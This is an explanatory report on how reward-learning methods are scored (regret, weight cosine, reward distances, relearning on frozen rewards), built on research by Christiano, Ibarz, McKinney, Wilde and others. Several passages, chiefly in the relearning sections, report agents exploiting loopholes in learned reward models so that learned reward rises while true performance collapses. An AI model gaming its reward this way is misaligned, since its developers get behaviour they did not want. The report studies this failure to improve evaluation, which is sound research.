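# Metrics for reward learning: what they measure and what they miss

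## What reward learning is and what it means to score it

Reward learning means inferring a reward function from human feedback, usually to train an agent or plan its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. A reward function is easy to write for chess, but not for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the robot's reward function would have to work from its sensor readings, and that an agent trained on a simple approximation often scores well but still does the wrong thing.

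Reward learning infers a reward from evidence people provide, instead of relying on a hand-written formula. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward inferred from an expert's recorded flights. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same idea applied to simulated robots, video games and ChatGPT. For language models, the learned reward is usually called a reward model.

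Researchers can't check a learned reward function against the person's actual one, so they compare methods using a few indirect metrics. The meaning of these metrics depends on definitions and on an assumption about how people behave.

### Policies, returns and rewards

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, either outright or as probabilities over actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the trajectory's return is the total reward along it, with later rewards counting for less:

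$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps adds 8.1 to the return. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, the average over whatever chance there is in the environment and in the policy itself. (There can be several optimal policies, which matters later.)

The true reward is the function that an evaluation treats as correct, and the learned reward is the function that a method outputs. The word "true" is too strong, because in experiments the researchers have almost always written this function themselves or taken it from a benchmark whose designers wrote it. In the simulated walking tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, the true reward is a formula in distances, positions and velocities. It describes walking forward adequately but is far from a full account of what someone would want from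 a walking robot.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and the human model

The two most common kinds of feedback are demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, and a method called inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. Arora and Doshi's running example is a car that has to merge into heavy traffic and can learn typical drivers' preferences from recordings of earlier merges. In a comparison, the person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed pairs of one- to two-second clips to contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Comparisons can work even when the person can't do the task. For example, few people could demonstrate good walking for a robot with many joints and no human shape.

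Every method infers a person's reward from evidence such as clicks or recorded drives, so it needs a human model, which is an assumption about how the person's reward relates to their actions or answers. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best option, so a single mistake would rule out the person's actual reward. The standard models therefore assume that people sometimes make mistakes, and that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

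For demonstrations the usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The coefficient $\beta$ stands for how reliably the person picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

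For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, G(\xi_1)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\, G(\xi_1)\big) + \exp\big(\beta\, G(\xi_2)\big)}$$

The probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two returns. With $\beta = 1$, equal returns give each trajectory a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

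These are really one model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each kind of feedback as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set holds the two trajectories on the screen, and in a demonstration it holds every trajectory that the person could have shown instead. The second set is much more informative and also riskier, because nobody observes it and the method may assume the wrong one. (A driver who stays in the slow lane may not have noticed that the fast one was free.)

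The Boltzmann model assumes that a person's errors are random and mostly small, so it does not describe someone who makes the same mistake every time. This matters for reward learning because, as *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) notes, if the model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, inverting it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. The model is still widely used, partly because its formula is easy to compute with. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to a person who is still finding out what they like, and has to add a separate assumption that the person's estimates converge, because the Boltzmann formula does not account for learning. A mismatch between a method's assumptions and reality is called misspecification.

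### From answers to a posterior

Given a human model, Bayes' rule turns feedback into beliefs about the reward. The method starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward. After each answer, the method uses the human model to calculate, for each candidate, how likely that answer would be if the candidate were the person's reward. It multiplies each prior probability by that likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose two candidates start at 0.5 each, and the observed answer had probability 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. Their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. This new distribution, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next answer.

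In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir worked this out for demonstrations and showed how an agent should use the posterior. To lose as little value as possible on average over the posterior, the agent should follow the policy that is optimal for the average reward. This works because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its value under the average reward equals the average of its values under each possible reward. Optimizing for the worst case would require a different rule.

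Computing the full posterior is infeasible for large neural networks, so most deep-learning methods fit the single reward that makes the recorded answers most probable. They sometimes repeat the fit several times on resampled data to roughly estimate the uncertainty.

### Why many rewards fit the same data

More feedback narrows the posterior, but only so far. Arora and Doshi note the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration from an optimal expert. Every reward also has less trivial alternatives. For example, multiplying all rewards by 2 doubles every return, so the best policy stays the same.

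Potential shaping is the subtler change. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and alter the reward like this:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The additions cancel along a trajectory, because each step subtracts what the previous step added for reaching the current state. On an endless trajectory, the only term left is $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negated potential of the starting state. No later choice affects this term, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced the idea as a safe way to give a learning agent hints. Klassen's 2016 lecture on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of an unsafe hint. A simulated bicycle rode in circles because it was rewarded for progress towards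 the goal but not penalised for riding away. A potential-based reward would have penalised riding away by as much as it rewarded riding back.

Which rewards can be told apart depends on the kind of feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterised the rewards that remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations cannot distinguish a reward from its potential-shaped versions. Comparisons by a person who always prefers the higher return cannot determine the reward's scale. Noisy comparisons provide information about scale because how often the person picks the better trajectory depends on how much better it is. Using them to determine the scale requires the noise to have exactly the Bradley–Terry form and $\beta$ to be known. $\beta$ and the reward enter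 the formula only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward that the researchers already know.

Two rewards can assign very different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour, in which case a metric that penalises the difference is penalising something that doesn't affect behaviour. But the rewards may be equivalent only in the environment that produced the data. If a reward depends on where an action leads, shifting reward from one possible outcome to another changes nothing as long as the average stays the same, but the shift can matter once the probabilities of those outcomes change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for this reason, rewards that agree perfectly in one environment can disagree without limit wherever a second environment's transition probabilities differ.

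### Alignment and the simulated user

In this report, alignment means acting as the people concerned want, including in situations that the evaluation did not contain. Robotics papers often use the same word for the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true reward weights. This report calls that quantity the weight cosine, because a high cosine is not the same as a robot doing what people want, and we need to examine how far the first is evidence for the second.

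Alignment in this sense is hard to measure directly. Arora and Doshi consider several ways to score a learned reward and settle on how much value its policy loses under the true reward, but they note that this requires knowing the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward of a real person, so researchers usually test with a simulated user, a program that answers queries from a true reward that they have written down and the learner cannot see. Ramachandran and Amir already tested this way, using random problems of 10 to 1,000 states and two artificial experts. One expert had not quite finished learning the task, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, which made the test harder than many later ones.

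Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) use simulated teachers in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons, because human input is too slow for comparing many algorithms and because a known reward lets researchers measure the return the trained agent earns. Their basic teacher adds up the true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the larger sum. Since no person is that consistent, they built variants that answer with Bradley–Terry noise, flip one answer in ten, weight the end of the clip more heavily, skip queries in which both clips are poor, or call near-ties equal. They concede that none of these alone may match a real person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts their error models to yes-or-no ratings of single clips.

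A simulation can rely on the same assumptions as the method it tests. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies learning from several experts, some of whom may be hostile. One of its experiments simulates the trajectories, the true reward and each expert's reliability, and the learner fits a reward of the same mathematical form as the true one. This is a fair check that the method works when its assumptions about the reward hold, but it can't show what happens when they fail.

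Some papers add a small trial with people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human labels over seven datasets, though on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The similar averages are mildly reassuring about simulated answers, but both use the benchmark's own score, so they don't show whether the labellers got the behaviour they would have wanted. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's cumulative reward displayed above it as a "soft reference". The volunteers may therefore have relied partly on the reward, as a simulated user does, rather than only on their own judgment of the clips.

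### A small example with two buildings

A robot has to choose route A, B or C in building one and route D or E in building two. Each choice is a single step, so a route's reward is also its return. There are four candidate reward functions, and R1 is the true one. The two posteriors over them are called "spread" and "concentrated".

| Candidate reward | A | B | C | D | E | Spread posterior | Concentrated posterior |
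|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (true) | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.05 |
| R2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1/3 | 0.025 |
| R3 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1/3 | 0.025 |
| R4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The robot follows Ramachandran and Amir's rule. For each route in its current building, it multiplies the route's value under each candidate by that candidate's probability and adds the products. It then takes the route with the highest total.

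The metrics to come each pick out a different part of this set-up:

- Regret is the best achievable return under the true reward minus the return of the policy being judged.
- Reward distances, the weight cosine among them, compare the learned reward with the true one directly.
- Policy agreement counts how often the learned policy does what the demonstrator did.
- Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons in which the learned reward scores the preferred item higher.
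- Posterior entropy measures how spread out the posterior is, and information gain how much a query narrows it.
- Query counts record how many answers a method needed, as a stand-in for human effort.
- Confidence bounds, ensembles and calibration concern how sure a method is, and whether it has reason to be.
- Relearning, which trains a new policy from scratch on the frozen learned reward, is one of the checks that remain when nobody can write down a true reward.

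## Regret under the true reward

Regret is the return that an agent loses by acting on a learned reward instead of the true one. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the learned reward, and $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward. Then

$$\text{regret} = J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R})$$

where $\pi^*_R$ is the best policy for the true reward and $\pi_{\hat R}$ is the policy that researchers get by optimising the learned one. The true reward scores both policies. The learned reward matters only through the behaviour it produces, so harmless changes such as rescaling need not cost anything.

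Arora and Doshi arrive at this kind of measure by ruling out two simpler ones. Subtracting one reward function from the other penalises harmless differences and can miss a small difference in a few states that changes behaviour completely. Counting the states where two policies disagree gives every disagreement the same weight, although a single wrong action may ruin the task. A difference in return weights each mistake by how much it reduces the return, and it is zero when two different policies are both optimal.

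The definition has one loose end. If the learned reward has several optimal policies, regret depends on which of them the optimiser happens to return. With the all-zero reward, for instance, regret can be anything from zero to the maximum. (Agents can solve some benchmark tasks with a constant reward, a problem for a later section.)

### Returned reward, ratios and value differences

Papers report regret in several forms. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, collect the ones common in robotics. Here they are for a policy that earns 8 where the best possible return is 10, and again after adding 100 to every return:

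| Measure | Formula | 8 out of 10 | 108 out of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned reward | $J_R(\pi_{\hat R})$ | 8 | 108 |
| Regret | $J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R})$ | 2 | 2 |
| Relative reward | $J_R(\pi_{\hat R}) / J_R(\pi^*_R)$ | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Relative regret | 1 − relative reward | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Adding a constant to every return doesn't change anyone's preferences, but it can raise the relative reward from 0.80 to 0.98. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that the ratio also has to be inverted when returns are negative, and normalised when they can have either sign. Plain regret avoids these problems but depends on the reward's units, so doubling the true reward doubles the regret. A regret of 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of returns that the task allows.

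Work on inverse reinforcement learning often uses the name expected value difference for regret averaged over the states in which the agent may start. A close relative is the inverse learning error, which Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, credit to Choi and Kim:

$$\text{ILE} = \lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} \rVert_p$$

The inverse learning error is $\lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} \rVert_p$, where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the true reward, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the learned one. With $p = 1$, the norm adds up the sizes of the differences across all states, and with $p = \infty$ it takes the largest. Unlike an average over starting states, the error also counts states in which the agent never starts. It ignores the sign of each difference, so if the expert is imperfect, a learner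 that does better than the expert scores worse than one that matches it.

Shahryari and Doshi's own application shows how a value difference can miss the purpose of learning a reward. A robot hides near a corridor, listens to a second robot on patrol, infers the patroller's reward and then tries to get past unseen. The inverse learning error compares how well the learned policy and the real one would patrol, but the intruder needs to know where the patroller will be. Two routes can be equally good under the patroller's reward, giving an error of zero, and still put the patroller in different places when the intruder moves. With physical robots, Shahryari and Doshi instead counted how often the intruder reached its goal unseen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with their method, 4 of 10 with a simpler method and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time.

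### From learned reward to score

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call the usual procedure the rollout method. After the learner fits a reward to demonstrations or answers, researchers use an optimiser to search for the policy with the highest return under that learned reward. They then run the policy in the environment and score the resulting trajectories with the true reward. The regret is the best achievable return under the true reward minus the policy's average score.

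In many robotics papers the optimiser is a planner. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) assumes a planner that always returns the best path for the given reward weights. Regret then depends only on the weights and the scene in which the robot plans. Slightly wrong weights often lead to the same path as the right ones, in which case regret is zero.

Reinforcement learning offers no such guarantee, and this affects both terms of the subtraction. In most simulated control tasks nobody knows the best achievable return, so researchers estimate it by training an agent on the true reward. In PointMaze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal, Gleave and colleagues' agents averaged a return of −5.19 when trained on the true reward and −5.57 when trained on a reward learned from comparisons, so the estimated regret is 0.38. With the wall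 moved, the averages were −6.59 and −5.04, which gives an estimated regret of −1.55. True regret can't be negative. Either the agents trained on the true reward hadn't found the best policy, or averages over nine training runs are too noisy for the comparison.

### Regret in the two buildings

The route example needs no training, because the robot can compare the average values of all the routes directly.

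| Posterior | Building | Average values | Route taken | True value | Best true value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | One | A 10, B 6, C 3 | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Spread | Two | D 3.3, E 6.7 | E | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Concentrated | One | A 5.5, B 6.05, C 9.2 | C | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Concentrated | Two | D 0.5, E 9.5 | E | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An evaluation held only in building one would give the spread posterior a perfect score, although the robot takes the worst route in building two. The spread posterior's average regret is 0.5 if 95% of the test runs start in building one and 5 if half of them do, even though the learned reward is the same. The comparison between posteriors also depends on the norm. The largest difference is 10 for both, which makes them look equally bad, but the sum is 10 for the spread posterior and 20 for the concentrated one.

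Now suppose the optimiser is weak and overlooks one route in building one. With the concentrated posterior, a robot that never considers C takes B, and its regret drops from 10 to 2. With the spread posterior, a robot that never considers A also takes B, and its regret rises from 0 to 2. So a regret of 2 can come from weak optimisation of either a bad reward or a good one.

### Optimisers that spoil good rewards

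Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object to judging rewards by optimised policies because the result combines the faults of the reward with those of the policy search. Separating them takes extra work. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, list four possible causes of a low game score. The reward model may not fit the answers, the agent may not maximise the learned reward, the people may label clips wrongly, or they may want something other than a high score. To check the first cause, they plotted learned against true reward over stretches of play. When a program had given the answers, the two matched reasonably well for most games.

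The choice of optimiser alone can change the results substantially. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison-based method of Christiano and colleagues using DQN instead of A3C as the reinforcement learning algorithm, and got significantly different scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which demand long exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, but adding a few expert demonstrations helped greatly. An agent that never reaches the rewarding parts of a game will score badly even with a good reward function.

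Potential shaping causes a subtler version of this problem. Shaping leaves the optimal policy alone, so in theory it can't affect regret, but it can make that policy much easier or harder to find. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, give the extreme case. Take a task with predictable transitions and no discounting, and use as the potential $V^*(s)$, the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. The shaped reward is then

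$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

When a reward is shaped using its optimal value function as the potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, by the amount of return the action loses. An agent can then behave optimally by taking the action with the highest expected immediate reward, whereas the unshaped reward may require planning over hundreds of steps. With a fixed training budget, two rewards that agree on every optimal action can therefore have very different measured regrets. Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not prevent this, because its training objective is the same for all shaped versions of a reward.

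### Good scores that hold in one environment only

The rollout method can also pass a faulty reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and has zero regret. If something blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

Their example with two small gridworlds concerns chance instead of access. Both reward functions send the agent along the same path when every move succeeds, so a test under those conditions can't distinguish them. When the agent can slip, only one of them makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 on a detour to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4 at a "cliff".

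Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found this kind of hidden difference in rewards learned by neural networks. They fitted the networks directly to the true reward on an expert's transitions in simple gridworlds, which is close to the easiest case for reward learning. Policies trained on the learned and true rewards earned almost identical returns. But one network's outputs were far from the true reward on hand-made transitions, and the researchers could describe a changed environment in which an agent following the learned reward would earn nothing.

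A low regret therefore applies only to the tested environment and starting states. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot that learns to carry dishes in one kitchen. Its score there gives no direct information about another kitchen, and they prove that in the worst case a good score in training guarantees nothing in a test. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) call a reward misspecified *in an environment* if its optimal policy earns less true return there than the best policy does, so the same function can be misspecified in one building but not in another.

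### Training a second policy on the same reward

Relearning tests the reward more severely without changing the environment. It freezes the final reward and trains a new policy on it from scratch. In most comparison-based methods, the policy and the reward develop together. The policy produces clips, people compare them, the reward model learns from the answers, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Papers usually report how well this policy does. If the reward describes the task, a new policy trained on the frozen reward should do about as well as the original policy.

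Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on nine Atari games, using the finished reward model from the best run for each game. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than the original ones, which had learned while the reward model was still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The learned reward in those three games rose steadily during training while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

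The original agents sometimes found loopholes too, and exploited them for a while. But the annotator kept seeing new clips and marked the useless behaviour down, and the next update of the reward model closed the loophole. A reward model that is updated this way needs to be accurate only about what the agent is currently doing.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this check in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the policy that trains alongside the reward the sampler, and the new policy trained on the learned reward the relearner. Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is little more than forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program answered 2,000 comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained in total, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they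 ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward, for a total of 50 relearners per setting.

Samplers that trained longer earned higher true returns, but their learned rewards produced worse relearners. A researcher who looked only at the sampler would have picked the 8-million-step setting, which produced the worst rewards for training new policies. The number of comparisons was the same throughout, and the relearners used the same algorithm and settings as the samplers, so these factors can't explain the reversal.

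McKinney and colleagues suspect that relearning fails because of the clips used to train the reward model. A sampler with a large budget soon runs well, so most of the clips it offers for comparison show good running. The reward model learns to tell good runs from slightly better ones, but few of its clips show the transition from flailing to running. The sampler can already run, but a new policy starts with random movements and has to learn to run with only the frozen reward to guide it. In the example data sets they plotted, the clips from an 8-million-step run are concentrated in the high-reward region, while those from a 1-million-step run cover the range more evenly. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since they did not test whether rebalancing the clips would restore relearning.

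The failure is easier to see in their second experiment, which uses a 20 by 20 grid. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inside half, where the agent earns reward, and an outside half. Samplers mostly stay inside, so the comparisons contain little about the outside, and the network's outputs there are close to arbitrary. Some outside cells can receive a higher learned reward than any inside cell. Because the grid is small, the researchers could compute the relearner's policy directly, without trial and error, so the relearner reliably headed for such cells. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

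They then trained five networks on resampled versions of the data and averaged their outputs. Where the data constrain the networks, their outputs roughly agree. Elsewhere their errors differ, and averaging reduces the false peaks. With this ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the improvement.

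In a smaller grid with a single goal in one corner, however, a larger training budget did not hurt relearning. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple environment the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward every time or explores too little and fails outright, with few outcomes in between. They also warn that the Atari failures may have a different cause, and that what helped in their small tasks may not help in large ones.

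### Relearning with other methods

Rewards inferred from demonstrations can fail the same test. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues tried two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains a reward network to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to earn that reward. The policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as training on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. In the same maze, a new policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored −5.57, so a learned reward can pass the test.

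Sapora and colleagues found such failures consistently in modern deep inverse reinforcement learning, even when the new agent trained in the environment where the expert had given the demonstrations. They attribute the failures to a change in the training loop. Older methods solved the whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the reward, so every candidate reward had already gone through a kind of relearning. Newer methods save time by improving the policy only a little between adjustments, so the final reward has only been used to improve a policy that was already nearly right. Relearning improved when they used ensembles of reward models, occasionally reset the policy to a random one, and used a more stable training objective. This makes the earlier gridworld result for ensembles look less like a quirk of one small environment, although Sapora and colleagues combined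 ensembles with other changes.

How long the new policy trains can matter too. McKinney and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models learned to exploit a reward model after training against it for too long, a problem that the section on preference accuracy describes.

### When a good policy is enough

McKinney and colleagues accept that if a policy only has to work passably in the environment where it was trained, its owner can keep the sampler and discard the reward. They argue, however, that such a method has learned a policy, with the reward as a training aid, and shouldn't count as reward learning. This is partly a dispute about names, but they also make a stronger, practical argument that people often want to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of network. The PointMaze results show what would happen if someone tried this with the adversarial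 rewards after seeing only the original policies' scores.

Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they froze it, so they recommend keeping a person in the loop for as long as the agent trains. This is a reasonable defence if people are available to give feedback and can recognise the bad behaviour. But each new agent then needs fresh feedback, which removes much of the benefit of a reusable reward.

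Which regret to report depends on whether people will use a finished policy or the learned reward. If they will use a finished policy, the relevant measure is that policy's regret in the environments and from the starting states it will encounter. If they will optimise the learned reward themselves, it is the regret of new policies trained on that reward for at least as long, and with at least as strong an optimiser, as they will use.

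## Distance between the learned reward and the true one

Regret scores a learned reward through a policy, so the result applies only to the environments where somebody ran the policy. A distance compares the two reward functions directly, so researchers can compute it without training anything. A small distance might also indicate that the learned reward will work well in untested environments, but only if rewards that are close together lead to similar behaviour. With the simplest distances, close rewards often lead to different behaviour.

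### Comparing the weights of a linear reward

In much of robotics, the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as its length and how close it comes to people:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

The designers choose the features $\phi$ and the robot learns the weights $w$. Comparing two rewards then means comparing two short lists of numbers. The usual measure is the weight cosine:

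$$\cos(\hat w, w) = \frac{\hat w \cdot w}{\lVert \hat w\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the learned weights $\hat w$ and the true weights $w$ is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores the lengths of the two vectors, which is sensible because doubling every weight doesn't change which trajectory is best. The alternative is the mean squared weight error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding weights. This depends on length, so it only makes sense if both vectors have the same scale.

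Wilde and colleagues point out that the cosine is attractive because it is the same for every scene with the same features, so it has no separate training and test values. But computing it requires the true weights, so it works with simulated users but not with real people.

The cosine similarity and mean squared error between weight vectors both depend on the units of the features. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the learned ones are (0.6, 0.4), which gives a cosine of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01. If the designers express the first feature in units ten times as large, its values shrink tenfold and its weight has to grow tenfold to give the same reward. The vectors become (5, 0.5) and (6, 0.4), so the cosine rises to 0.9995 and the mean squared error to 0.505, even though the rewards and the robot's behaviour are unchanged.

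Cosine similarity can also make a learned reward seem closer to the true one than it is. Two unrelated vectors with many weights, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, have a cosine of about 0.75.

### Equal distances, unequal paths

Wilde and Alonso-Mora show the main weakness with a vehicle that drives at constant speed and chooses how tightly to turn on its way to a goal. The reward has two features, path length and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), both negated so that short, smooth paths score higher. The user weights them equally. Two estimates of these weights, A and B, are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The example uses two scenes, with the goal in a different place in each.

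| Weights | Cosine | Squared error | Return, scene 1 | Regret, scene 1 | Return, scene 2 | Regret, scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| A (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.01 | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| B (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.01 | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

Neither weight measure can tell A from B. In the first scene B loses more than six times as much as A, and in the second B is perfect and A isn't. (The published table gives B's relative reward in the second scene as .1, evidently a misprint for 1, since B's return equals the best possible one.)

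The cosine similarity between the learned and true weights doesn't show how much an error affects the robot's behavior, because the planner can produce the same path for many different weights and then a very different path after a small further change. For example, a robot will pass close to one side of an obstacle over a whole range of weights, until path length matters enough that it switches to the other side. An error in the weights is harmless unless it crosses that switching point, in which case it may make the path much worse. The switching point depends on the scene, which the cosine doesn't take into account.

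### Two worst cases and their limits

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove in their first theorem that regret has no upper limit for any cosine below 1. The same holds for the squared error. To see why, suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the estimate is B, and the features of two paths differ by (10, −11). The robot takes the first path because it is better by 1.6 under B, but that path is worse by 0.5 under the true weights. If the feature difference is a thousand times as large, the loss is 500, while the cosine is still 0.98.

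The theorem relies on features that can be arbitrarily large. In a fixed scene they are bounded, so a high cosine does limit the regret. If both weight vectors have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, the regret is at most $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times the largest distance between the feature vectors of any two available paths. For a cosine of 0.98, that is a fifth of the largest distance. This bound can still exceed the difference in true return between the best and worst paths. For example, if every shorter path is also jerkier by about the same amount, the paths differ widely in their features but hardly at all in their return.

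The second theorem makes the earlier warning about kitchens exact. However close to 1 the relative reward is in training, in some test scenes it is not guaranteed to be above 0. So the two families of measures fail in different ways. The cosine covers all scenes but gives little information about any of them, while the relative reward is accurate for one scene and may be uninformative about the next.

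### How well the cosine tracks return in practice

Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran simulations on three tasks. One was path planning with a third feature for closeness to people. The second was a driving simulator used in many papers on reward learning, with features for speed, lane keeping, heading and distance from another car. In the third, a robot arm served drinks. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors, used some as the true weights of simulated users, and treated all 100 as possible estimates for each user. They then calculated how strongly relative reward in one scene correlated, across the estimates, with the cosine and with relative reward in another scene. They repeated this with 40 random seeds, for 1,000 pairs of a user and a scene.

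| Task | Features | Cosine with relative reward: mean | Lowest to highest | Training with test reward: mean | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 3 | 0.41 | −0.30 to 0.96 | 0.44 | −0.50 to 0.97 |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 | −0.39 to 0.96 | 0.48 | −0.57 to 0.90 |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | −0.06 to 0.87 | 0.80 | −0.21 to 1.00 |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how close a relationship is to a straight line. The ranges matter more than the means, because the cosine predicts return very well for some users and scenes, while for others a higher cosine goes with a lower return. In some path-planning scenes, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the normalised relative reward. In easy scenes the cosine understated how good the estimates were, and almost any estimate with a cosine above 0.5 was close to optimal.

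Return in a training scene predicted hardly better than the cosine for two of the three tasks. But in driving, the rank correlation was 0.76, so return in one scene often ranked the estimates in roughly the right order, even when the size of the differences did not carry over.

The estimates in this experiment were random rather than learned, which could bias the result in either direction. A real learner's estimates are mostly better than random, so the range of cosines would be narrower and the correlation probably weaker. On the other hand, a learner finds out from its queries which paths the user prefers, so its remaining errors may do little harm.

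The second effect appears in the driving simulation of Wilde and colleagues, where simulated users moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one of two trajectories. After 20 queries, one method of choosing queries had reached a cosine of 0.86 and another 0.76, but both had a relative reward of 1. Random queries reached a cosine of 0.75 and a relative reward of 0.97. A gap of 0.10 in the cosine therefore came with no difference in relative reward, while a gap of 0.01 came with a 3% loss. If only the cosine had been reported, the first method would have looked clearly better than the second.

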